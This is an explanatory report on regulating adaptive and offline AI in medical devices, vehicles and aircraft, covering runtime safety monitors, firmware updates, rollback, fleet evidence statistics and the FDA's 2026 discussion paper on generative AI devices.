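A common objection to fixed limits is that a monitor cautious enough to be safe will interfere so often that the complex component is hardly worth having. For example, many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. A monitor that treated that vehicle as stationary would require 52 metres, so it would brake in ordinary traffic.

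If the monitor also had data showing that the vehicle ahead was doing 20 m/s and could not brake harder than 5 m/s², it would need a gap of only 12 metres, because both vehicles would take 40 metres to stop once their brakes were on. But if the vehicle ahead could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 25 metres and the safe gap would be 27 metres. A less conservative monitor needs more information about the world, and engineers must then assure that information as well.

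A small error rate can also cause frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly triggered the backup, a false alarm would occur about every three hours. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching to and from the backup.

On the F-15, the floating limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, but it caused a few when the pilots flew aggressively. In some simulations it disengaged the network almost immediately, typically with the most severe failures, when the pilot would most want help. Larson and colleagues overcame this by replacing the simulation's pre-programmed stick movements with recorded inputs from a human pilot, who could compensate for the failure. The team also set the limiter separately for each type and size of failure. They could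 do that because they had chosen the failures, whereas real damage would be unexpected. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of tuning the whole system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

The harm from a false alarm depends on the backup. An insulin pump that returns to its preset rate for half an hour controls blood sugar somewhat less well, while a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. The F-15 tests were less demanding than real damage would be, because disengaging the system left the pilot with an undamaged aircraft, whereas after a real failure the conventional controller would have to fly a damaged one.

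Researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary switching by letting the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller passes limited information to the complex one. The paper proposes closer cooperation in how a vehicle perceives its surroundings. Such designs may allow smaller margins, but engineers must then show that a fault in the learned component cannot spread to the monitor.

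### When limits are enough

Fixed limits can replace approval of each change if engineers can specify the unsafe region, the device can detect early enough that it is approaching that region, and a known action leads away from it. The systems above meet these conditions to different degrees, but a model that diagnoses disease from scans mostly does not.

| System | Can engineers write down the unsafe region? | Can the device measure it in time? | Is there a known escape? |
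|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a learned planner | Yes, a gap too short to stop in | Yes, if its sensors detect the obstacle | Braking |
| F-15 | Yes for acceleration, only roughly for structural loads | Acceleration yes, loads only from the ground | Conventional control, if the aircraft is sound |
| Insulin pump | Yes, glucose that is too low or too high | Mostly, though sensor readings lag behind the blood | Partly, since pausing delivery does not remove insulin already in the body |
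| Brain stimulator | Yes, stimulation outside the range the patient tolerates | Yes | Constant stimulation at a known setting |
| Diagnostic model | No, because a wrong answer looks like a right one | No, the diagnosis may take months to confirm | Yes, a doctor can read the scan |

Suppose a diagnostic model estimates a 3% chance of cancer from the scan of a patient who has a tumour. The figure is within range, and it would be sensible for most scans. A monitor could detect the error only if it could determine that this patient has cancer, which is the model's own task. A second model could check the first, but both might miss the same tumour. If the second were reliable enough to overrule the first, the hospital could use the second instead.

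Alert totals also reveal little. If 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer, a model that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 50 healthy people raises 59 alerts. If the model then changes itself and finds only 8, with the same 50 false alerts, it raises 58. The number of missed cancers has doubled from one to two, but a monitor that counts alerts would not detect anything unusual.

A monitor can still catch other faults in a diagnostic system, such as a blurred image or a scan from an unapproved machine, and pass those cases to a doctor. Under the coverage rule that ASTM wrote for aircraft, the doctor provides a recovery function for every scan, but the monitor covers only the faults it can detect. Sending every scan to a doctor would cover the faults the monitor misses, but the model would then not save the work it was meant to save.

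Fixed limits can still work for the device's alert threshold, because the manufacturer can test every permitted setting in advance. But newly learned parameters need a fresh test on patients with known diagnoses.

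## What is lost when a device is offline

Fixed limits work without a network link, but they cover only dangers that engineers can specify in advance. For everything else, regulators rely on oversight after approval. Someone has to know which software each device runs, learn of failures, deliver corrections, and stop people from using a dangerous device. Under the UN vehicle rules, a link makes much of this possible through over-the-air updates and in-service monitoring. When a device is offline, each of these tasks needs another method.

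| Task | With a link | Without a link | Weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the version | The device reports it | A part number, or a signed file that a technician checks | Nobody knows until someone looks |
| Learn of failures | The device sends reports | A log that a technician reads at servicing | News arrives late |
| Deliver a fix | Download | A cable, memory card or short-range radio | Someone has to bring the device in, or visit it |
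| Stop use | A remote lock or warning | An expiry date, a legal order to the operator, or a safe reduced mode | Some devices cannot safely stop |

### Signed files and local logs

An offline device can use a digital signature to check who issued a software file and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot receive notice that the manufacturer has withdrawn the file. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key, and the device verifies the signature with a matching public key installed at the factory. GE Aerospace's *Navigation Database Services* describes a similar check in a tool for aircraft navigation data, which opens only files with a valid signature and valid check codes. Old copies of a withdrawn version still carry a valid signature, so the check does not show that a file is still safe to use.

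In an adaptive model, the maker's signature covers only the device's starting parameters. The device could add a signed log entry whenever it changed them, so investigators could later reconstruct what it was running, but the entry would not show whether the change was an improvement.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), which concerns equipment that blocks network attacks, lists what a local log should hold, including the time, the device, the model version, the model's confidence, the action taken, any human override and any return to an earlier version. Medical devices and vehicles could log much the same information. If a technician reads the log once a year, though, a failure goes unseen for six months on average.

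Users do not reliably report problems before a device is next checked. The Heart Rhythm Society describes a fault in about 12,000 Abbott Aveir pacemakers that switched some of them into another operating mode, which staff could detect only at a clinic visit. Four patients noticed a faster heartbeat, but 13 others with the fault had no symptoms. A log could have recorded this fault because the device changed mode, but it could not record that a diagnostic model had missed a tumour, because the device cannot detect its own error.

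### Navigation data that expires every 28 days

Aviation has long put expiry dates on information that goes out of date. The FAA reissues its coded instrument flight procedures, the routes and approaches that aircraft follow when pilots cannot navigate by sight, every 28 days. One edition ran from 9 July to 6 August 2026, when the next replaced it. Avionics companies convert the data for their own equipment, and the operator then loads it into the aircraft.

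The FAA releases each edition of its navigation data about three weeks before it takes effect. Pilots must have current data to fly by instruments but not by sight, so an aircraft with an expired database can still be flown by sight. If an edition expires during a flight, the operator needs a procedure for checking that the data remain accurate, such as comparing the old and new charts before departure. According to Garmin's *Database Management*, the company's cockpit unit shows when each database takes effect and expires, and turns the expiry date amber once it has passed.

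A learned model could carry an expiry date too, but the date would be harder to choose. Airspace changes take effect on published dates, while models lose accuracy at very different rates. The device would also need a reliable clock and a safe way to operate after the model expires. A hospital can stop using an expired diagnostic program and have doctors read the scans, but a pacemaker has to keep working.

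### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2017, the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. Someone with commercially available equipment could have used the pacemakers' radio link to drain the battery or change the pacing. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. According to the FDA's notice, reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

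The notice gave failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they give these rough totals:

- the old firmware reloads because the update did not finish: 0.161%, or about 750 devices,
- the device loses its programmed settings: 0.023%, or about 107 devices,
- the device stops working completely: 0.003%, or about 14 devices.

The FDA therefore advised doctors to weigh the update for each patient and, for patients who depended on pacing, to consider installing it where a temporary pacemaker was available.

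Most patients did not get the firmware update. A 2020 study by Saxon and colleagues found that only 24% of active devices had it, according to Qian, Channels and colleagues in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. That figure also covers implanted defibrillators, which received a similar update in 2018. Worldwide, 9 of 220,500 pacemakers needed replacement because of the update, a rate close to the one in the FDA's notice. Patients who depended on their pacemaker were less likely to have the update, and Saxon and colleagues considered deferring it justifiable because nobody had reported an attack. Low take-up was therefore partly a reasonable medical decision, although the data do not show how many patients never heard about the update.

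The home monitors that communicate with these implants were online, and a security patch had reached nearly all of those in use. This left many patients with a patched monitor and an implant that still ran old firmware. Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator connected to and disconnected from its monitor several times in a short period. The old firmware flagged this as a possible attack and switched the defibrillator to backup mode, which treats any heart rate above 146 beats per minute as dangerous. Her own threshold had been 160. She received two shocks about two hours apart, which her doctors attributed to a fast but less dangerous rhythm, but they could not confirm this because the defibrillator stores no heart signal in backup mode.

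Roughly 250 of some 83,000 similar defibrillators (about 0.3%) went into backup mode for this reason, and none of those affected had the new firmware. When only part of a system is online, the manufacturer has to test each new version of one part with every old version of the other that is still in use. The case also shows that a reduced mode needs its own safety evidence, and that a device should keep recording while in that mode.

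Clinics can make updates easier to get by installing them during visits that patients already make. For a later fault in some Abbott defibrillators, the Heart Rhythm Society's *Abbott Bluetooth Component Issues with Certain ICDs and CRT-Ds* explains that a routine check with the clinic's programming device also installs the new firmware.

### An aircraft fleet corrected in three days

Offline devices can be updated quickly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and EASA (2026) traced the weakness to a software update. Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency order the same day. The order, which EASA restated in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), barred affected aircraft from flying after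 29 November until a mechanic had replaced or modified the computer concerned. The only exception was up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work.

Airbus said that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work on 1 December. Mechanics identified the computers by part number and restored the previous software version. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that this took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, but that some older ones needed new hardware.

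Airlines know where their aircraft are and have mechanics at airports, and EASA can forbid an aircraft's next flight. No regulator can suspend a pacemaker's use in the same way. A home blood-pressure monitor is harder to reach than either, because it has no regular servicing and its maker may not know who owns it.

### How much a fleet's record proves

A long record without failures is useful evidence about a device, but how useful depends on whether the devices are alike. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

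p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 devices, each has had 100 uses, and none has failed.

| What the devices have in common | Uses that count as evidence for one device | Upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All run the same locked model | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Each group of 100 shares a version | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
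| Each has learned separately | 100 | 3 in 100 |

The bottom row is 10,000 times weaker than the top row, although the devices in both have the same perfect record. The middle row could describe 100 hospitals that have each retrained a model and installed it on 100 devices.

Even when devices have learned separately, the full record puts an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the fleet's average failure rate. But an average can hide a bad device. If one of the 10,000 failed in 2% of uses, it would add only 2 in a million to the average, and it would have a 13% chance of completing its 100 uses without a failure. A regulator might accept that for the fleet as a whole, but the device's owner would still face a 2% chance of failure at each use. The record also covers only the parameters that the devices had at the time, so even the average may change if they learn something new.

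Most adaptive devices would be partly alike, since they start from the same model and learn within limits. One way to express this is to count each use of another device as a fraction w of a use of one's own:

effective number of uses = 100 + 999,900 × w

If w = 1, the devices are identical, and if w = 0, data from the other devices provide no evidence about this one. With w = 0.01, the effective number is about 10,100 and the bound is again about 3 in 10,000. A value for w is hard to justify, because the manufacturer would have to show how far differences in what devices have learned can change their behaviour, and it could not do that without collecting data from many of them.

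Whether two devices are similar enough to share evidence also depends on what the evidence is about. If two heart monitors use the same network except for the final step, which decides whether a heartbeat is abnormal, evidence about one monitor's processing speed applies to the other, but evidence about how often it misses abnormal heartbeats may not apply at all.

Even the bound in the top row is weaker when devices are offline, because only uses that someone has checked can count. If technicians had read the logs of a quarter of the devices, the bound would rise to 12 in a million. Even this assumes that the unread devices are no worse than those whose logs were read, which is doubtful if owners throw away devices that fail.

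### Can a device test its own update?

A disconnected adaptive device could in principle test each change itself instead of relying on outside evidence. Learning on a small device is already practical. *BioTrain* (2026) describes a method for retraining models of body signals on a device with under a megabyte of memory and under 50 milliwatts of power.

Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Prototype Head Adaptation for On-Device ECG Personalization on PSoC 6*, adapted a heartbeat classifier to individual patients on a cheap microcontroller. They froze most of a small network, which turns each heartbeat into 32 numbers. The device averages these numbers over a few of the patient's normal beats and, separately, over a few abnormal ones, then assigns each new beat to the nearer average. With ten labelled beats of each kind, the macro-F1 score rose from 0.646 to 0.797. This score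 combines missed cases and false alarms for both kinds of beat, and its maximum is 1. The adaptation took 0.23 seconds.

The study had no safety test that could reject a bad adaptation, and its labels came from an archive of expert-annotated recordings. A new monitor at home may record hundreds of normal beats before an abnormal one, and nobody is there to label it. Silva and colleagues also tried adapting with normal beats alone, which raised the score only from 0.649 to 0.699. In real use, the monitor would have to identify the normal beats without expert labels, and any abnormal beat it misclassified as normal would shift what it treats as normal.

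Testing takes more labelled cases than learning does. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) calculate how many trials are needed to show that an update has not lowered a robot's success rate by more than 5 percentage points. In their example, an update must pass three comparisons with earlier versions, and the chance of ever accepting a bad update must stay below 5%. Each comparison needs 117 trials, even if the old and new versions get the same result on every trial. A heart patient with one confirmed abnormal episode a week would take more than two years to supply that many.

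Every further attempt needs fresh cases and a stricter limit. Ma and Wu set that limit with the same formula that Sun and colleagues use for their lifetime error budget. Ma and Wu tried 256 proposed updates in a simple simulation of a robot pushing objects. Their test accepted none with 200 trials per update, 81 with 2,000, and 229 with 20,000, and no accepted update broke the rules.

Testing updates before accepting them also limited how much the robot learned. In runs of 2,000 trials each, where accepted updates shaped later learning, the robot that tested its updates finished with a success rate of 59.6%, against 31.4% for one that never changed. A robot that accepted every update without a test reached 100% if it also practised old tasks, but only 28.1% if it learned from the newest task alone. The simulated tasks were easy, so the 100% is weak evidence of how real robots would perform.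 But the results show that a test can block most useful learning when cases are scarce, and that a robot that learns without tests can end up performing worse than one that never changes.

Whether a test is worth having depends on how bad the bad updates are. According to *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), updates improve a system on average only if

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L

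where π is the share of proposed updates that help, α and β are the shares of helpful and harmful updates that pass the test, G is the average gain from a helpful update and L the average loss from a harmful one. Suppose 60% of updates help and the test passes 80% of those. If a harmful update costs four times what a helpful one gains, the test may pass at most 30% of harmful updates. If it costs 100 times as much, as a missed heart attack might compared with a few fewer false alarms, the test may pass only 1.2%. Adding more tests does not help if they all miss the same bad updates.

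The manufacturer could store a labelled test set on the device before sale, which would catch an update that had lost basic abilities. But the set would come from other patients and become outdated as the device aged, so the test might reject an update that suited this patient's current condition or pass one that fitted past conditions. Like any reused test data, the set would also become less reliable with each use.

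Memory limits the size of such a set more than processing time does. The microcontroller that Silva and colleagues used needs 11.4 milliseconds per heartbeat, so it could process 10,000 stored beats in about two minutes. But in their format those beats would take up 8 megabytes, and the chip has one megabyte of permanent storage.

### Going back to the old version

A device that cannot test an update thoroughly can keep the previous version and restore it if the update causes problems. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) proposes this for a watch that identifies its wearer by their pulse. The watch would learn overnight and restore its old parameters if the new model's confidence fell below 80% the next day. The researchers did not test this safeguard, and confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy because a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

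*FedOAED* (Howlader, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a rollback rule to federated learning. Each device makes an extra adjustment to its copy of the model and undoes it if the error on a sample of its own data rises by more than a set tolerance. On standard benchmarks, the complete method did better than its strongest rivals in most cases, with the largest gains when the devices' data differed greatly and only 1% to 2% of devices took part in each round. But the check uses the device's own training data, so it would not reveal a model that had learned its local cases too closely. The method also needs a server to combine the results.

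Even when a device can return to an earlier software version, it must first detect the problem. Rollback can't undo harm already done to patients, and it may reopen a security hole that the update closed.

*SoftModel* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement: a working copy of the model learns while users rely on a separate approved version, which it replaces only if it passes a test on data kept out of training. For hospitals that train a model jointly, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that each site check a new version locally, that a small pilot group use it first, and that everyone return to the last approved version if performance drops.

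A disconnected device could combine these ideas with servicing by learning in a working copy that controls nothing. At the next visit, a technician would send that copy to the manufacturer for testing on recent, independent cases. The patient would wait months for the benefit, but the change would be manual and somebody would have checked it. This would be too slow for a device that needs to adapt within days, such as an insulin pump, for which fixed limits work better.

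### What a device gains by being offline

A device with no link is harder to attack. *Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* warns that an attacker who can abuse a manufacturer's remote update mechanism may be able to install malicious software on a whole family of devices. Without such a mechanism, the attacker has to reach the devices one at a time or tamper with the equipment that services them. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* describes a 2018 FDA warning about weaknesses in one example of such equipment, the Medtronic programmers that clinics use to update heart implants. The programmers received their own software over a network or from a USB stick.

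A manufacturer cannot change an offline device without the owner's knowledge. A hospital that has checked a locked model on its own patients can be sure that the same model will be running next month, and a faulty update cannot spread to every device overnight. An adaptive model lacks much of this advantage because it can change without a connection.

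## What these rules offer for general-purpose AI on devices

A hospital that keeps a locked tumour detector offline knows which software it will be running next month and has a fair idea of how that software will behave. It would know much less about how a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, would behave. Such a model can do many tasks its maker did not list in advance, and its owner can give it a new one by typing a sentence, without changing the model file.

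### What can run without a network

Memory is the main limit on the size of model a device can run. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good tablet. One with 400 billion would need 200 gigabytes and a much larger computer. The smaller model can answer questions, summarise a nurse's notes or describe a photograph offline. Its answers can't account for a drug recall issued after its training ended unless someone loads the notice onto the tablet.

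Some robots carry general-purpose models too. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot's own computer and turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. The company said developers could adapt it to a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, so a robot can gain abilities after sale that its first tests did not cover.

Medical devices are further behind. In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. The agency has given a few such products "breakthrough" status, which can speed up review but does not permit sale. They include features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. Other products stay outside FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors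 a generative feature that offers wellness advice, and said the feature needed no submission.

### Why frozen parameters do not freeze behaviour

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, and the user's question is often a small part of that text:

answer = f(instructions, saved notes, retrieved documents, tool results, question; θ)

As before, θ is the set of learned parameters. On a hospital tablet, every other item can change while θ stays frozen.

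The instructions are standing text that the manufacturer or hospital places before each question. If a hospital adds "keep answers under 30 words", the model may drop a warning that it used to give at the end. Saved notes can go out of date, as with the patient who stopped taking warfarin. Retrieval software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. If it picks five documents from a store of 1,000, it can pick about 8 trillion different sets.

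Tools can also cause errors. Suppose the tablet reads a blood-pressure cuff, and the hospital buys a new cuff that reports in kilopascals. A healthy 120 mmHg now arrives as 16. A conventional program would reject that number if its programmer had set a valid range, but a language model might treat it as a reading from a dying patient.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA notes that medical devices that use generative AI can change through their models, prompts (the instructions given to the model), retrieval strategies and guardrails. The agency also asks about conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into advice on what to do.

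Working offline removes some of this variation, because the device cannot search the web and nobody can change its model remotely. But notes and local documents still build up differently on each device. Even if ten thousand tablets have identical parameters, the behavior of one may therefore be only weak evidence of how the others will behave, as it would be if each had learned separately.

Even if a manufacturer fixed the instructions, closed the document store, removed the tools and deleted all notes after each session, users could still ask anything. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's device centre in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* as writing that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

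### Can the manufacturer list the changes?

A predetermined change control plan works if the manufacturer can name its planned changes and the test each must pass. A manufacturer that uses a language model can still name some changes, such as a reworded instruction or a new clinical guideline in the document store, but it can't describe what will be different in the next version of a model that another company develops. Those differences can be large, as Sun and colleagues found when they replaced the language model in their AI agent. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, also points to the tension between plans for predefined changes and systems whose changes are hard to specify in advance.

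A narrower product would fit better, such as a device that only turns dictated notes into a list of the patient's medicines. Its plan could name "a newer language model" as a change, require the new version to find at least 98% of the medicines in a fresh set of notes, and strictly limit how many it invents. The FDA might still find a complete replacement too broad, since it asks for separate justification even for a change to a network's structure. No plan would cover notes and instructions the owner adds, because the manufacturer does not make those changes. The Dutch proposal to audit carmakers' AI management would avoid the need for a list of planned changes, but an auditor would still have to know what the product is supposed to do.

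### Does the version number identify the behaviour?

A vehicle inspector can use an RXSWIN to identify which approved software a car should have. This works well for the parameters of a frozen language model, since the inspector can check whether a copy matches the registered hash. But if two cars' assistants have saved different notes about their drivers, the cars may respond differently to the same request even though they have the same RXSWIN.

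Regulation No. 156 defines software broadly, so a carmaker could reasonably register the assistant's standing instructions and stored documents along with the model's parameters. If the car also deleted the assistant's notes after each journey, the software identification number would cover everything that determines the assistant's output except the driver's words, the sensor readings and any random choices the model makes. Drivers would lose the assistant's memory, which is much of its appeal. A carmaker could keep the memory by limiting the assistant to functions that don't affect the car's approval, such as music, and giving it no control over the brakes.

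### Does every function trace to a requirement?

Avionics developers would have difficulty even with a language model that never changed, because it has thousands of abilities that no written requirement calls for. An airline might want help with checklists, but the same model can also write poems and give confident advice about flying with ice on the wings. Tests can show that the model handles the checklists, but not that its other abilities will never surface at a bad moment. Paul and colleagues had this problem with a far smaller network.

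The first issue of the planned standard for learned software would not help with language models, because it covers only supervised learning and developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train these models. EASA has also left generative AI for later.

DO-178C's practice of separating functions by their importance carries over to general-purpose AI. A voice assistant could be limited to passing a radio frequency to a conventional program. Aircraft voice radios commonly offer 760 channels, so engineers can test that program on all of them. The program could not detect a misheard frequency, such as 125.1 instead of 121.5, because both are valid, so it would show the number and wait for the pilot to confirm it. The assistant's language model would then need little assurance of its own, provided that a missed or wrong suggestion has only minor effects.

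### Can a monitor recognise an unsafe output?

Physical limits transfer best to general-purpose AI. A monitor that caps the speed and force of a robot's arm works the same way whether the arm's commands come from a language model or a fixed program, and the evidence that it works stays valid after any change to the model, its notes or its instructions.

A robot can move gently and still hand someone the wrong pills. To prevent that, a safety monitor would need data on what is in the bottle and what the doctor prescribed. If every bottle has a barcode and a pharmacist has loaded the patient's prescription list, a short program can check the barcode against the list and stop the robot if they don't match. This works because the barcodes and list narrow the task enough for an engineer to write down what counts as a mistake.

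Free-text advice offers no such check. A monitor could block any answer that mentions a dose above a set maximum, but it could not reliably catch a calm, well-written answer that tells someone with chest pain to lie down for an hour, for the same reason it cannot catch a tumour that a diagnostic model has missed.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

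Formal policy could take several months to years, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA took about five years to go from its first paper on change control plans to final guidance. But Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, so individual decisions may set precedents long before guidance appears.

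The FDA would place each function on a risk grid with two axes. The first measures how independently the function acts, from giving neutral information such as a risk score, to giving advice that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with no supervision. The second measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although both functions only give advice. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

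Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not make directive advice count as less directive. Covington points out that the FDA has not yet worked out how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes.

**Competency assessment.** The FDA is considering assessing devices in a similar way to new doctors, who take exams and then practise under supervision rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. The assessment would start with benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic. The manufacturer would test the finished product as users receive it, because the model alone may behave differently. The assessment would have ten elements in four groups, and a device would need only those that suit its purpose and risk.

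| Group | Abilities under test | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | Sounding certain about outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Generalisability | Consistency, performance across groups of patients | Changing the advice when a patient rephrases the question |
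| Independent action | Planning steps and using tools safely | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

Too much caution also counts against a device, for example if it refuses questions it should answer or sends everyone to the emergency department. The manufacturer would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model.

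Clinical confirmation would follow in one of five forms. The manufacturer could run the device on past patients' data, run it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, test it with trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

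The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text that may include the exam questions. A high score would then show that the model has memorized the answers, and be weaker evidence of how it would treat a new patient. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists contamination of this kind among the problems with public benchmarks.

**Repeated benchmarking.** The manufacturer could repeat the tests after a change to the model, instructions, retrieval or guardrails, and perhaps periodically, and compare the results with the first ones. It would need fresh questions each time. For an offline product with frozen parameters, retesting a clean factory copy would reveal almost nothing, since that copy has not changed. The manufacturer would have to test copies that contain the notes and documents from devices in use, which means collecting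 those files, including their owners' medical details.

**Changes by the model's developer.** Many companies will build devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that they adapt for their product and often get from another company. If the model runs on that company's servers, the developer can change the device's behaviour overnight without the device maker doing anything. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes. It is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Change control plans are one possible tool. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

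A model stored on the device can't change in this way, so an offline product avoids one of the FDA's main worries. But it also doesn't receive the developer's corrections.

Device makers often know little about how someone else's model works. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily submit a confidential "master file" about a model, which device makers could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, the file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests, and the developer's commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A device maker with enough purchasing power could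 demand the information by contract, but a small one would have to rely on the developer's interest in the medical market.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations.

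Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, strongly favours trading some study before sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, is more doubtful that this trade will happen. *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), by Lenz, notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

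The agency is already testing a similar arrangement in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies may collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The arrangement depends on a connection, which a phone service always has.

A rough calculation shows how much. If a device turns out to be worse than the regulator accepted,

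extra harmful answers = extra error rate × answers per day × (days to notice + days to correct)

If 1,000 devices each give five answers a day, and 2% of the answers are harmful instead of the 1% the FDA had accepted, the devices give 50 extra harmful answers a day. Clinicians would need to review about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A connected fleet produces that many in a few hours. If the review took a week and the correction went out the next day, the devices would give about 400 extra harmful answers in total.

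Now suppose the devices are offline and a technician visits each one once a year. If collecting and reviewing enough logs takes a month, and each device is then corrected at its next visit, the average delay is about seven months and the total exceeds 10,000. A letter telling owners to stop using the device would reduce that total, but only if the manufacturer knew who the owners were.

An offline device should therefore have stronger evidence before sale than a connected one with the same function, or stay low enough on the risk grid that even 10,000 wrong answers would do little harm. A device that connects briefly once a week falls in between, and the manufacturer could work out the acceptable uncertainty from the longest gap it expects between connections.

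### Responses from industry, medicine and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The disagreement began before the paper. After an FDA committee met to discuss generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to approval (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

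The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes as a way to think about risk. It wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them, because the line between neutral and directive information is unclear. It also worries that if a small difference in wording moved a product into a much stricter category, companies might design around the boundary and pay less attention to the actual risk.

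The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. This preference is reasonable, because a model that passes a broad medical exam may still be bad at adjusting insulin. Tests of one narrow task would also make a change control plan workable. But the FDA already plans to fit its benchmarks to each device's intended use, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary.

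The FDA and the Chamber disagree more substantially about tools for patients. The FDA is considering whether these are riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber opposes presuming that they are and wants the agency to look at what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. Someone who uses an offline device alone at home has no reviewer, so the Chamber's criterion would lead to much the same result there as the FDA's.

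Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is fair for the parameters and factory instructions, but less convincing when a hospital has added its own documents or rewritten the instructions, since the maker may never have seen the result. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

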